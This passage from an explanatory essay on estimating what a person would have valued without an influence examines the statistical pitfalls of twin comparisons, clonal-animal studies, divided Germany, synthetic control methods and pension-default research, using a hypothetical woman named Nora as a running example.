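Even the 0.88 overstates what an observer could usually learn, because it describes how alike twins' true values are, and nobody has Edith's true value, only her answers to some questions. The authoritarianism scale that Kandler and colleagues used had four items, and its internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, was 0.59. If that figure is taken as the reliability, 59 per cent of the variance in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise.

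Suppose that twins' true values correlate at 0.88 and Edith fills in a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.59. There are three correlations we might use:

- Edith's score and the score Nora would have got correlate at 0.59 × 0.88, or about 0.52.
- Edith's score and Nora's true V(0) correlate at √0.59 × 0.88, or about 0.68.
- Edith's true value and Nora's true V(0) correlate at 0.88.

We need the middle figure because we have Edith's score and want Nora's value. It leaves about 0.74 of the original spread. The uncorrected 0.52 would leave 0.85, which is too pessimistic because part of that spread is noise in a questionnaire Nora never filled in. The corrected 0.88 would leave only 0.47, which is too optimistic unless someone has measured Edith almost perfectly. Longer questionnaires, repeated on several days and supplemented by reports from people who know her, would bring the middle figure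 closer to 0.88.

### Why Nora and not her sister

The formula also treats Nora as a randomly chosen member of an ordinary pair of twins. But there may be a reason the movement won over Nora and not Edith. Perhaps Nora had always been the one who joined clubs. If twins whom such movements win over would otherwise have scored 1.5 points below the formula's prediction, Nora's V(0) is 4.7 instead of 6.2, and we couldn't learn this by studying Edith.

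Zellers and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a twin who likes cannabis may move to a state that allows it. Even before 2014, when Colorado's first recreational shops opened, the twins who now live in legal states reported slightly more use than the others, 13.3 days compared with 10.2. The researchers could adjust for this because they had each twin's earlier answers, but there are no earlier answers for Nora. Even with the adjustment, the researchers warn that some unrecorded difference between the twins might explain the within-pair effects.

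Comparing twins can even magnify the bias from such a difference. Twins often meet the same influences, so a comparison within pairs discards much of the variation in exposure. Suppose an unrecorded trait that twins do not share affects both how many videos people watch and what they value. If twins' viewing correlates at ρ, the bias from this trait in a simple linear model is 1/(1 − ρ) times as large within pairs as among strangers. It is twice as large at ρ = 0.5 and five times as large at ρ = 0.8. The twin comparison is still better if what twins share was the bigger source of bias, but the data don't show whether it was.

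This may explain why Bjørndal and colleagues found that long unemployment and lasting financial difficulties predicted depression more strongly within pairs than in the whole sample. They write that the reason is unclear. One possibility is that the twin who lost a job was already in worse health than her sister.

Errors in recording exposure bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Let b be the true effect of watching videos, λ the reliability of the viewing records, and c the correlation between twins' recorded viewing. With no confounding at all, a comparison of strangers finds an effect of λb, and a comparison of twins finds

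b × (λ − c) / (1 − c).

If λ is 0.7 and c is 0.4, comparing strangers shows 70% of the true effect, and comparing twins shows only 50%. Researchers would normally take that drop to mean that family background explains part of the association, although here it explains none.

Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error*, simulated 500 samples of 2,000 sibling pairs to measure how often this mistake would happen when the effect was entirely causal. With a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4 between siblings' recorded exposures, about 90 per cent of the samples gave statistically significant evidence of family confounding, although there was none. When both numbers were 0.6, the sibling estimate fell to zero because every recorded difference between siblings was an error. Comparisons of identical twins are especially prone to this mistake because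 their exposures tend to be the most alike.

In the cannabis study, measurement error is unlikely to explain why the link with financial distress disappeared within pairs, because a postcode is a reliable record of where someone lives. People's memories, years later, of how many hours they spent watching propaganda would be much less reliable.

Interference distorts sibling comparisons too. If the videos lower Nora's independence score by 3 points, and her talk about them lowers Edith's by 1, comparing the two would show an effect of only 2. Interference also makes the prediction for Nora too low. If Edith scored 8 before those conversations, the formula with r = 0.6 would have predicted 6.8 for Nora from that score, instead of 6.2.

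Twins may be especially prone to this. Kandler and colleagues found that influences that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings mattered little for authoritarianism at 15 but significantly in adulthood. They suggest that twins share friends and shape each other's politics as they grow up. An observer might therefore prefer a twin who lost touch with Nora before the videos began, although such a twin may be less like her than most twins would be.

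### Identical animals that grow apart

Suppose Edith never heard of the movement, the questionnaire is perfect, and only chance decided which twin the videos reached. Experiments on genetically identical animals suggest that Edith's values could still differ from Nora's V(0).

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 paper by Freund and colleagues. They put 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure for three months and tracked them with 20 antennas. In each of four periods, they calculated how evenly each mouse covered the territory and added the result to a running total. The variance between mice in this total was 22 times as large after the last period as after the first. Mice that roamed more widely also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning, with a correlation of 0.46.

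The factor of 22 is less dramatic than it sounds, because adding up four periods would have multiplied the variance by 16 even if every mouse had kept its initial difference from the others. But the first period would then have predicted how fast each mouse's total grew, and it did not do so reliably. Much of the difference between the mice therefore seems to have developed during the experiment. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) followed 38 mice for 12 weeks and also found growing differences.

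Mice that live together might push one another into different roles. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested this idea with the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. They isolated 31 fish on the day of birth in compartments with the same water, food and temperature. After seven weeks, they recorded how far each fish swam in five minutes, and repeated the test until each fish had four measurements. Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in distance. Two other groups had lived with other fish before being isolated, 31 fish for their first week and 32 for their first four weeks. Neither group showed significantly more or less individuality than the fish isolated from birth. The clones varied about as much as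 non-clonal fish of a related species.

These experiments measured swimming rather than values, so they cannot show how far human twins' values drift apart by chance. The researchers also could not rule out tiny differences in the fishes' surroundings, but Nora and Edith had fifty years of much larger differences. If small accidents can make clones in near-identical tanks develop differently, part of Nora's V(0) probably comes from events that no relative shared and nobody recorded.

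In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 Amazon mollies from 13 mothers for twelve hours a day over their first four weeks. Some of the fish lived in water with a predator's scent. These fish swam more slowly on average and stayed closer to shelter, but individual differences grew with age to a similar extent in both groups.

Which mother a fish had accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in swimming speed but only 2 per cent of the variation in use of shelter. Stable differences between individual fish accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in speed and 27 per cent of the variation in use of shelter. A sister would thus be a good guide to how fast a fish swims but almost no guide to how much it hides. The mothers' own behaviour predicted neither. Correlations between human twins also vary widely by trait, from 0.88 for authoritarianism to 0.28 for concern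 about the next generation. So even if Nora and Edith had always agreed about religion and money, that would be weak evidence that they agreed about independence.

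## Divided Germany: one population as the baseline for another

One relative's score reflects the accidents of that person's life, but such accidents average out across a whole population. Germany was a single country until 1945 and was then divided until 1990, with East Germans living under a communist system and West Germans outside it. Economists have therefore used West Germans to estimate East Germans' V(0), the opinions they would have held without communism. East Germans' V(1) is the opinions they hold now.

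### What East Germans wanted from the state

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey that began in the West in 1984 and added the East in 1990. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for people's financial security in five situations, choosing from five answers that ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The table gives the percentage who chose "only the state" or "mostly the state". East Germans here are people who lived in the East before reunification, wherever they lived afterwards.

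| Financial security | West 1997 | East 1997 | West 2002 | East 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In unemployment | 63 | 79 | 65 | 77 |
| In illness | 35 | 53 | 40 | 52 |
| Of families | 33 | 49 | 32 | 46 |
| In old age | 38 | 56 | 37 | 49 |
| When needing care | 41 | 56 | 44 | 53 |

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln then adjusted for age, sex, marital status, education, occupation, employment, household size and income. Coming from the East still raised the probability of favouring the state by 14.5 to 17 percentage points in 1997, depending on the question.

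Income is hard to adjust for here. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln adjusted for it to separate a change in taste from self-interest, since poorer people gain more from redistribution. But they also think that communism made the East poorer. Without it, a typical East German would probably have earned more, so matching her to a West German with her present income pairs her with someone who is poor for other reasons. An observer who wants her V(0) should match on characteristics from before the influence. Household income mattered little, but when they also adjusted for the public money flowing to each federal state, the East-West gap shrank by about a quarter. That quarter may not be a change in taste, but it is still part of the difference between V(1) and V(0).

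The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under communism. It was 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier, and 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who were fourteen or younger at reunification. In the West, older people tended to want less from the state than younger people did.

Between 1997 and 2002 the gap narrowed on all five questions, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln extended the trend in a straight line. The gap on care had shrunk by nearly half, so it would close about 11 years after 1997. The gap on families had shrunk by only a seventh, so it would take 35 years to close. Counted from 1990, the range is roughly 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations. They attributed about two thirds of the narrowing to people changing their minds and the rest to younger people replacing older ones.

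Convergence slowed after 2002. When the panel repeated the question in 2017, 27 years after reunification, East Germans still favoured the state more than West Germans did. The adjusted gap on illness was 9.8 points, only 1.5 points smaller than in 2002. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close, and the gap on care, at its own pace, would take 208. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three survey years, the gap did not narrow significantly on any question after 2002, so most of the later convergence came from younger generations replacing older ones.

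Even that change is incomplete. People born in the 1990s never lived under communism, yet those with at least one parent from the East wanted more from the state in 2017 than those with Western parents. In a sample of fewer than 900, the difference was statistically significant for families and weaker for old age. Their own birthplace made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for their parents' origins. So a person born after an influence ended may still be a poor comparison, and if Nora had a daughter, the same doubt would apply to her.

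The rate at which parents pass on a value can also change. Doepke and Klasing (2026), in *Preparing Kids for Capitalism*, found that after reunification the correlation between parents' and children's risk tolerance fell by more than a third in East German families, while the correlations for trust and patience rose. They suggest that parents taught their children attitudes to risk that would suit a market economy, and that the family came to matter more for trust and patience once the state withdrew. Anyone who used pre-1990 correlations to predict a child's values from a parent's would have been too confident about risk and not confident enough about trust.

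### A border that was already there

The gap measures an effect of communism only if the two populations would otherwise have been alike. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that they would have been, and point out that in 1928 the regions that later became East and West Germany had the same average income per head, 1,203 marks.

In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) used county records and found large differences in other respects between the areas that became West and East Germany. The Allies agreed on the border in 1944 and followed the boundaries of existing German states and provinces, rather than simply dividing the country where their armies had stopped, so the border separated regions with distinct histories. The table shows percentages for counties in the later West and East, and the difference between the two sides among the 59 counties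 that touched the later border.

| Before the Second World War | West | East | Difference at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of workers, 1925 | 35.6 | 47.4 | +7.3 |
| Self-employed share of workers, 1925 | 27.3 | 18.9 | −3.9 |
| Communist vote, 1924 | 5.0 | 9.9 | +2.1 |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, 1924 | 25.4 | 40.6 | +2.8 |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49.0 | 91.0 | +9.9 |
| Women in formal work, 1925 | 32.5 | 38.5 | +3.7 |

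Across all counties, the left did 15.2 points better in the East, which is about the size of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured seventy years later. The match may be a coincidence, because voting for the Social Democrats in 1924 is not the same as wanting the state to provide for old age, and much of the West voted for a Catholic party that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln describe as fairly friendly to state intervention. But two regions can evidently have equal incomes and different politics. Comparing only neighbouring counties across the border helps, since their differences in left-wing voting and religion are too small to distinguish from chance, though they still differ in blue-collar work.

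The East then lost more than the West at the end of the war. War damage was lower there, at 686 Reichsmarks per head against 839 in the West, but the East paid 1,065 Reichsmarks per head in reparations against 23, and lost dismantled equipment worth 384 against 60. By 1948 the East's industrial capital was at 69 per cent of its 1936 level, while the West's was above its 1936 level. In 1946 the Soviet zone had 74 men for every 100 women, compared with 79 to 84 in the other zones. People who grew up where factories had closed and many fathers were absent might have wanted more from the state even if East Germany had become a democracy in 1949. Whether that counts as part of the influence depends on whether the alternative history leaves out the Soviet occupation or only the government that followed it.

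### The fifth who left

Until the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, East Germans could leave through Berlin fairly easily. Becker and colleagues estimate that about 875,000 people left for the West up to 1949 and 2.75 million from 1950 to 1961. The Soviet zone had about 18 million inhabitants in 1946, so roughly one in five left.

The fifth of East Germans who left before 1961 were not a random sample. Of those who had been working in 1939, 30 per cent had held white-collar jobs, against 20 per cent of local West Germans, and 61 per cent had more than basic schooling, against 39 per cent. In surveys from 1991 onwards, those who had left wanted a smaller role for the state than even lifelong West Germans did, although their decades in the West may have contributed to this preference. Bauernschuster, Falck and colleagues argue in *The shadows of the socialist past* that those who stayed were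 probably less self-reliant than the average West German even before the regime had taken full effect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows which way this biases the estimate. Suppose there are 100 Easterners and 300 Westerners, 40 per cent of each group favour the state, and communism changes nobody's values. Twenty Easterners then go west, and only four of them favour the state.

- The 80 who stay include 36 supporters of the state, or 45 per cent.
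- The West now has 124 supporters among 320 people, or 38.75 per cent.

If the least sympathetic people leave East Germany for the West, the estimated effect of communism is too large, because their departure raises average support for the state among those who stay and their arrival lowers it in the comparison group. The V(0) of those who stayed is 45 per cent, but the West German average would give an estimate of 38.75 per cent. A survey would therefore find a gap of 6.25 points, all of it due to migration.

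In the most extreme case, where none of the twenty leavers favours the state, the gap is 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 points. That is less than the 14.5 to 17 points that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found, so departures alone probably cannot explain the gap on the four questions where Western support was around 40 per cent or lower. Departures and pre-war differences together might explain much of it.

The people who left may also have been less political than this calculation assumes. Eder and Halla (2018), in *On the Origin and Composition of the German East-West Population Gap*, compared neighbouring counties on either side of the line. The population on the eastern side fell by almost 20 per cent between January 1945 and October 1946, and the gap grew by only 5.1 percentage points more in the next fifteen years. Eder and Halla conclude that most of these people were fleeing violence by the Soviet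 army rather than socialism. Border counties may be unusual, since about three quarters of departures nationally came after 1949. But even people who fled for their safety were more skilled than those who stayed, and in Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's data educated and better-paid people want less from the state, so the bias probably still runs in the same direction, though it may be smaller.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a gap caused only by who had left would not shrink within the same individuals, and between 1997 and 2002 it did. This is a good argument against selective departure as the whole explanation but a weaker one against it as a partial explanation, because the gap stopped closing after 2002, and what remained might be a difference older than communism. The age pattern is also ambiguous, because anyone old enough to decide to leave before August 1961 was born by the mid-1940s,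 and those generations have the widest gap.

Becker and colleagues still answer "certainly yes" to the question of whether communism had an effect. They do not re-estimate its size, but they think studies of political preferences risk overstating it. They have more confidence in some comparisons among East Germans. For example, birthday cut-offs for starting school gave some children a year more of socialist schooling than others of almost the same age, and families' politics are unlikely to explain which side of a cut-off a child was born on. This comparison can show the effect of one extra year, but not what the children would have valued with no socialist schooling.

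Becker and colleagues note that the departures could also be counted as part of what communism did. That is reasonable if the question is about the East as a whole, because driving people out is one way to change a population's average opinion. But it is a mistake if the question is about one woman who stayed, because her neighbour's move to Hamburg changed the average around her without changing her own V(0).

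### West Germans had been influenced too

West Germans did not live under communism, but they spent the same years in a market economy with American aid, rapid growth and their own institutions. Becker and colleagues describe how the East encouraged women to take jobs while the West German system deterred mothers from working full time. A gap between East and West Germans in attitudes to working mothers therefore reflects the influence of both systems.

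Let E and W be average support for some view in the East and the West, and N what it would have been under neither system. Then

E − W = (E − N) + (N − W).

The surveys measure the left-hand side, but they cannot separate the two terms on the right. The 18-point gap on old age in 1997 could mean that communism raised support by 18 points, that life in the West lowered it by 18, or that each accounts for 9 points of the gap. It's also unclear what N would be, since Germans after 1945 were going to grow up under some government, with its schools and taxes.

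Western opinion also kept changing. On illness, Western support for state responsibility rose from 35 to 40 per cent between 1997 and 2002, while Eastern support fell only from 53 to 52. Most of the narrowing came from the change in Western opinion, so it is poor evidence that East Germans were recovering values that communism had taken from them.

An observer might instead look for uninfluenced people inside the East. In 2018, East Germans in the panel answered questions about their lives before reunification. About a fifth of them had joined the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 and had no earlier ties to the regime. In 1997 these opponents had also favoured the state more than West Germans did, and the difference was significant on four of the five questions. Perhaps communism had shaped their values even though they opposed it, or perhaps their families had always differed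 from West Germans. Either way, opposing the regime did not make them resistant in the sense of having an unchanged V(0).

If the two populations were otherwise comparable, the West German average would still give a narrower estimate, of what East Germans would want had they spent those years in the Federal Republic. That is one specific alternative to life in East Germany, and another country, or a weighted mixture of several (synthetic control, which economists often illustrate with German reunification), would represent a different one. But the estimate describes the values of people with another upbringing, not those of a person left alone. Nora had lived for fifty years before she saw the videos, whereas someone born in Leipzig in 1960 had no earlier adult values for communism to replace.

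### One East German

Suppose all these problems were solved, and West Germans showed exactly what East Germans would have thought, on average, had they lived in the Federal Republic. Dieter, an invented East German, said in 1997 that the state should provide for people in old age. Of every 100 East Germans, 56 gave that answer, and on this assumption 38 would have given it without communism.

If communism turned nobody against the state, those 38 are all among the 56, and the probability that Dieter would have given the same answer anyway is 38 out of 56, or about 68 per cent. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln considered whether living under an intrusive government makes people want less government. They rejected this for East Germans on average, but it may be true of some. If so, fewer than 38 of the 56 would have given the same answer anyway, and the probability for Dieter is below 68 per cent.

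Someone acting for Dieter would therefore know only that he would more likely than not have held the same opinion without communism, and even that depends on how many people communism pushed the other way. Whether a person came from the East or the West accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in answers to this question, and the rest is among people from the same side of the border.

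## Building a composite from several people: synthetic control

West Germany differed from the East even before 1945, and it is hard to name a single country that would have been a better comparison. Economists who face this problem often combine several countries. Their method, synthetic control, finds the weighted average of unaffected countries that most resembled the affected one before the event. They then use that average's later path as the estimate of what would have happened to the affected country without the event. The same method can choose the weights when the composite is made of people.

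### West Germany without reunification

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, asked how rich West Germans would have been if Germany had not reunited in 1990. West Germany is the affected country here, whereas it was the comparison in the studies of political values. The candidates for the composite were 16 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only five received a weight above zero: Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09).

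The table gives averages for the 1980s, with corrections from the *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025). The last column is an average of the 16 countries, weighted by population.

| Before reunification | West Germany | Composite | Austria alone | All 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 14,817 | 15,038 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 35.3 |
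| Inflation rate | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Industry share | 34.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 44.4 |
| Investment rate | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 25.7 |

The composite is close to West Germany on everything except inflation, which was unusually low in West Germany. Its income also followed West Germany's closely from 1960 to 1990, although the only income figure used to set the weights was the average for 1981 to 1990. Abadie (2020) explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* that this worked because incomes in rich countries tend to move together.

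Soon after reunification the two lines separated. In the 2015 version of the study, West German income per head averaged about 1,600 dollars a year less than the composite's up to 2003. By then the composite's income per head was about 12 per cent higher.

### Choosing the weights

Let unit 1 be the affected country and let j run over the comparison countries. X_hj is country j's value on characteristic h, and w_j is its weight. The method picks the weights that minimise

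Σ_h a_h (X_h1 − Σ_j w_j X_hj)²

subject to w_j ≥ 0 for every j and Σ_j w_j = 1.

The number a_h sets how much a mismatch on characteristic h counts. One way to choose it is to split the years before the event in two, compute weights from the earlier half, and keep the values of a_h whose weights best predict the later half. If Y_jt is country j's income in year t, the estimate of what unit 1 would have earned without the event is Σ_j w_j Y_jt, and the estimated effect is Y_1t minus that sum.

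Only a few countries get any weight, so readers can use what they know about those countries to judge the result. Abadie points out that reunification may have diverted demand and investment from Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands to East Germany. If so, the composite is poorer than it should be, and the true loss to West Germany was larger than the gap. Nora's Sunday lunches with Edith would cause the same kind of error.

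Ordinary regression also amounts to a weighted average, but its weights can be negative. For West Germany, regression gives Greece a weight of −0.09, Portugal −0.08, Italy −0.05 and Spain −0.01, so its estimate goes up when Greece gets poorer.

### Pretending that France had reunified

Abadie and colleagues used placebo tests to check whether the gap could be due to chance. They pretended that each of the other 16 countries had reunified in 1990 and built a composite for it from the rest. For each of the 17 countries, they divided the typical gap after 1990 by the typical gap before. West Germany had the largest ratio, about 16. If reunification had made no difference and every country had been equally likely to have the largest ratio, the probability that West Germany would have it was 1 in 17, or about 0.06.

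In another check, Abadie moved the supposed date of reunification back to 1980. The composite still tracked West Germany through the 1980s, and the gap still opened around 1990. Dropping any one of the five countries from the composite also left an estimated loss.

Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, found that the original study had labelled its incomes as constant 2002 dollars when they were in current dollars. Abadie and colleagues corrected the label in an *Erratum* (2025) and noted that the estimated percentage effects do not change. Removing inflation does weaken the placebo result. West Germany still has the largest ratio, but it drops from about 16 to about 4. Current dollars had made the mismatches of the 1960s look small because incomes were much lower in the dollars of that time.

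Francis also objects that the study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could exaggerate the loss. Francis repeated the analysis with real incomes, using each year from 1960 to 2003 in turn as the reference year for prices. Only 8 of the 44 versions gave a probability below 0.10, which with 17 countries requires West Germany to rank first. Abadie and colleagues published a response to Francis in the same year. Reunification may well have cost West Germans about as much as the study estimated, but the placebo evidence for it is much weaker than the ratio of 16 suggested.

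### A composite for Nora

Suppose, contrary to Nora's story, that a survey had measured how much she cared about independence ten years ago and again five years ago. Suppose it had also measured this in a colleague, a neighbour and Edith, none of whom ever encountered the movement.

| Person | Ten years ago | Five years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Edith | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Colleague | 4 | 6 | 4 |
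| Neighbour | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Let e, c and n be the weights on Edith, the colleague and the neighbour. A composite that matches both of Nora's earlier scores must satisfy

e + c + n = 1

6e + 4c + 9n = 6

8e + 6c + 6n = 7.

Since c + n = 1 − e, the third equation becomes 6 + 2e = 7, so e = 0.5. Then c + n = 0.5 and 4c + 9n = 3, so n = 0.2 and c = 0.3. No weight is negative, so the composite is allowed. The weights are the same as in the first example of a composite, so the composite's score today is again 6.5. That score is the estimate of Nora's V(0), and it implies that the videos lowered her score by 4.5 points.

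The perfect match was easy to get, because three weights can usually satisfy three equations. If Nora had been in a bad mood five years ago and answered 6 instead of 7, the weights would have been 0 for Edith, 0.6 for the colleague and 0.4 for the neighbour, and the match would still have been perfect. The estimate would have moved only from 6.5 to 6, but Edith's weight would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.

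The weights in the German study can be unstable in the same way. When Abadie and colleagues allowed only three countries, the best composite was 59 per cent Austria, 26 per cent United States and 15 per cent Japan. After they adjusted the incomes for inflation, the best three-country composite was about a third of each. So a weight of 0.5 on Edith doesn't mean that Nora is half like her sister.

### Why the record has to be long

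Abadie uses a simple model to explain what a long record adds. Applied to people, it describes person j's score in year t, without the influence, as

V_jt(0) = δ_t + θ_t Z_j + λ_t μ_j + ε_jt.

Here δ_t is a drift that everyone shares. Z_j stands for recorded traits, such as age, and μ_j for unrecorded ones, such as a need for approval. θ_t and λ_t measure how much those traits matter in year t, and ε_jt covers passing influences like Nora's bad mood.

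Suppose a composite has Nora's age and income but much less need for approval. It might still match her in two surveys if passing moods happen to offset the difference, but that is unlikely to continue for thirty surveys. A composite that matches her for that long probably resembles her in traits that nobody recorded, which ordinary matching can't establish. Abadie reports a proof that, if the composite matches the whole record exactly, the upper limit on its bias shrinks as the record gets longer and grows as passing influences get larger. The limit also grows with the number of candidates, because a larger pool makes an accidental match more likely.

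By this standard, synthetic control probably needs a longer record for a person than for a country. Income per head averages out the luck of millions of people, while one person's answers to a short questionnaire contain a lot of noise. People's values may also move together less than the incomes of rich countries do.

The real Nora has no record. An analyst can still find weights that reproduce her age, income and education, but the estimate will then be wrong by λ_t(μ_Nora − Σ_j w_j μ_j), apart from noise, and the analyst has no data to bound that error. The composite then rests on the same resemblance assumption as any other matched group.

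Placebo tests can still help a little. The analyst can hide each comparison person's current score and predict it from the others' scores and the recorded traits. If the predictions miss by 2 points on average, the analyst shouldn't assume that an estimate for Nora is more accurate than that. But the test involves only people the videos never changed, so it can't show whether Nora was already more drawn to groups than others with her age and income.

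Synthetic control can update a baseline but can't replace a missing one. If a record did exist, the composite would adjust it only slightly. In the example, Nora's score of 7 from five years ago is already a good guess at her V(0). The composite lowers it to 6.5 because the scores of people who resembled her have since fallen by half a point.

Even with a good record, the analyst must make choices that affect the answer. In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) ran simulations based on data from Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from mineral revenues. They conclude that a closer match before the event is not a sound reason to prefer one version of the method over another, and that leaving out other characteristics can harm the estimate even when the match looks good.

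Choices that look trivial can change how much importance synthetic control gives each trait. Analysts who include a trait with several categories, such as marital status, usually leave one category out. This doesn't affect a regression's predictions. But in an example by Pickett and colleagues with three categories, a common version of synthetic control gives another trait an importance of 25, 28 or 46 per cent, depending on which category is left out. An analyst who tries all three could pick the answer they like best. Abadie's safeguard is to fix and publish the weights before looking at any outcomes. For Nora, that would mean settling the composite before anyone sees what Edith, the colleague and the neighbour score today.

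### People whom no mixture resembles

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest score in it, as long as the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If nobody in the comparison group scores above 9, no composite will score 10.

It can also be impossible for a composite to match someone who isn't extreme on any one measure. Suppose Nora had scored 8 in both earlier surveys. Both scores are within the range of the other three people, who scored from 4 to 9 in the first survey and from 6 to 8 in the second. But only Edith scored 8 in the second, so a composite that scores 8 there must be Edith alone, and she scored 6 in the first. The closest composite is 54 per cent Edith and 46 per cent neighbour. It scores 7.4 and 7.1 in the earlier surveys and 7.9 today.

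An exact match quickly becomes less likely as the number of recorded traits grows. Suppose 16 comparison people are picked at random from a population whose traits scatter symmetrically around the average. A theorem J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 gives the chance that some composite of the 16 exactly matches a person who is average on every trait. The chance is 94 per cent with five traits and 15 per cent with ten. It is lower for anyone further from the average. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the match is poor, which would rule out many of the people whose values were most distinctive.

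### Reaching past the comparison people

One remedy is to match changes instead of levels. The analyst subtracts each person's own earlier average from their scores, so a composite can track Nora's ups and downs even if she always scored higher than everyone in it. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) applies this to a simulated unit that starts below all 14 comparison units, and bases one of its allowances for error on the largest error in placebo tests on those units. Matching changes still requires a record of the person's earlier scores. It also assumes that unusual people change as others do, which may not hold for someone who already scores 9 out of 10 and has little room to rise.

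Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, keep the ordinary composite and add a correction for whatever it fails to match:

estimate = Σ_j w_j V_j + [m(X_Nora) − Σ_j w_j m(X_j)].

V_j is person j's score today, and m is a model that predicts today's score from earlier information X. Suppose that, in a larger group, each extra point ten years ago is associated with 0.2 more points today, and each extra point five years ago with 0.5 more. The Nora who scored 8 both times was 0.6 points above her closest composite ten years ago and 0.9 points above it five years ago. The correction is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.6, which raises the estimate from 7.9 to 8.5.

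A correction like this can amount to giving some people negative weights. Matching both of her 8s exactly would require weights of 1 for Edith, 0.4 for the neighbour and −0.4 for the colleague, giving an estimate of 7 + 3.6 − 1.6 = 9. If the colleague then became a point less independent, the estimate of Nora's independence would go up by 0.4, which would be hard to defend to a judge. The estimate is also noisier. If each person's score contains an independent random error of the same size, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 1.32 here and 0.50 for the ordinary composite, so the variance is about 2.6 times as large.

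Ben-Michael and colleagues limit the correction with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from the ordinary synthetic control weights. A heavy penalty keeps the estimate near 7.9, while a light one lets it approach 9. They suggest choosing the penalty by testing predictions on data from before the event, which again requires a record. The correction also assumes that the pattern among ordinary people continues beyond their range, where there is nobody to check it against.

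A different penalty guards against composites made of people who are nothing like Nora. Someone who scores 0 and someone who scores 10 average to 5, but neither tells us much about how a person at 5 would have changed. Abadie describes a version, which he developed with Jérémy L'Hour, that minimises

‖X_1 − Σ_j w_j X_j‖² + κ Σ_j w_j ‖X_1 − X_j‖².

The first term is the mismatch between Nora and the composite, and the second is the average mismatch between her and each person in it. The weights stay non-negative, so this version does not extrapolate. In the original example, where Nora scored 6 and then 7, the squared distances from her are 1 for Edith, 5 for the colleague and 10 for the neighbour. A large κ puts all the weight on Edith, which reduces the method to a comparison with one relative. The estimate is then 7 instead of 6.5, and the composite no longer matches Nora's second score.

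### Tests on patients

*Synthetic Survival Control* (2025) includes a more direct test than a placebo. It estimates how long a group of American patients would have survived if their doctors had kept prescribing one treatment instead of adopting another. The researchers then compared this estimate with data they had set aside on American patients who did get the first treatment. The two survival curves were close, and stayed close when the researchers redrew the comparison groups at random 500 times. *Psych-ECA* (2026) uses partly artificial data to benchmark similar methods in psychiatry.

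Both concern groups of patients, and neither estimates what one person would have valued. The survival study's answer could be checked because some patients of the same kind had received the other treatment. The equivalent for Nora would be people who never saw the videos but would have been changed by them, and nobody knows who those people are.

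## Pension enrolment: using people who resist an influence to judge those who do not

An observer could compare Nora with viewers who resisted the videos, but those viewers may have valued different things from the start. Goldin and Reck worked out the mathematics of this problem for the default on a pension form and applied it to nearly ten thousand employees of an American company.

### The same pension with a different form

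The company, a large health care and insurance firm, added 50 cents to each dollar an employee paid into its retirement savings plan, up to 6 per cent of salary. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join (opt-in). After that, the company enrolled them at 3 per cent of salary unless they declined (opt-out). Participation was 49.1 per cent among people hired in the year before the change and 85.9 per cent among those hired in the year after.

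These can't both be the share of employees who wanted to join, so some employees must have gone along with whichever default they were given. This section calls those employees swayed, even if the default happened to be what they wanted. Resistant employees, whom Goldin and Reck call "consistent", would have made the same choice under either form.

They need four assumptions to find out what the resistant employees wanted:

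1. What employees want does not depend on the default (frame separability).
2. The default an employee met is unrelated to how that employee would choose under either form (frame exogeneity).
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults wants that option (the consistency principle).
4. Nobody does the opposite of the default, joining only when it is to stay out and staying out only when it is to join (frame monotonicity).

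The first would fail if new employees read automatic enrolment as advice from the company and came to want the plan. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely, because employees who joined under the old form did not move their contributions towards the new default of 3 per cent.

The second depends on how alike the two groups of recruits were. Among the earlier recruits, 48 per cent earned less than $30,000, compared with 58 per cent of the later ones, who were somewhat younger (Goldin and Reck 2018, *Online Appendix*). Goldin and Reck regard the groups as similar. But younger and lower-paid employees want the plan less, so participation would probably have risen slightly more if the groups had been identical.

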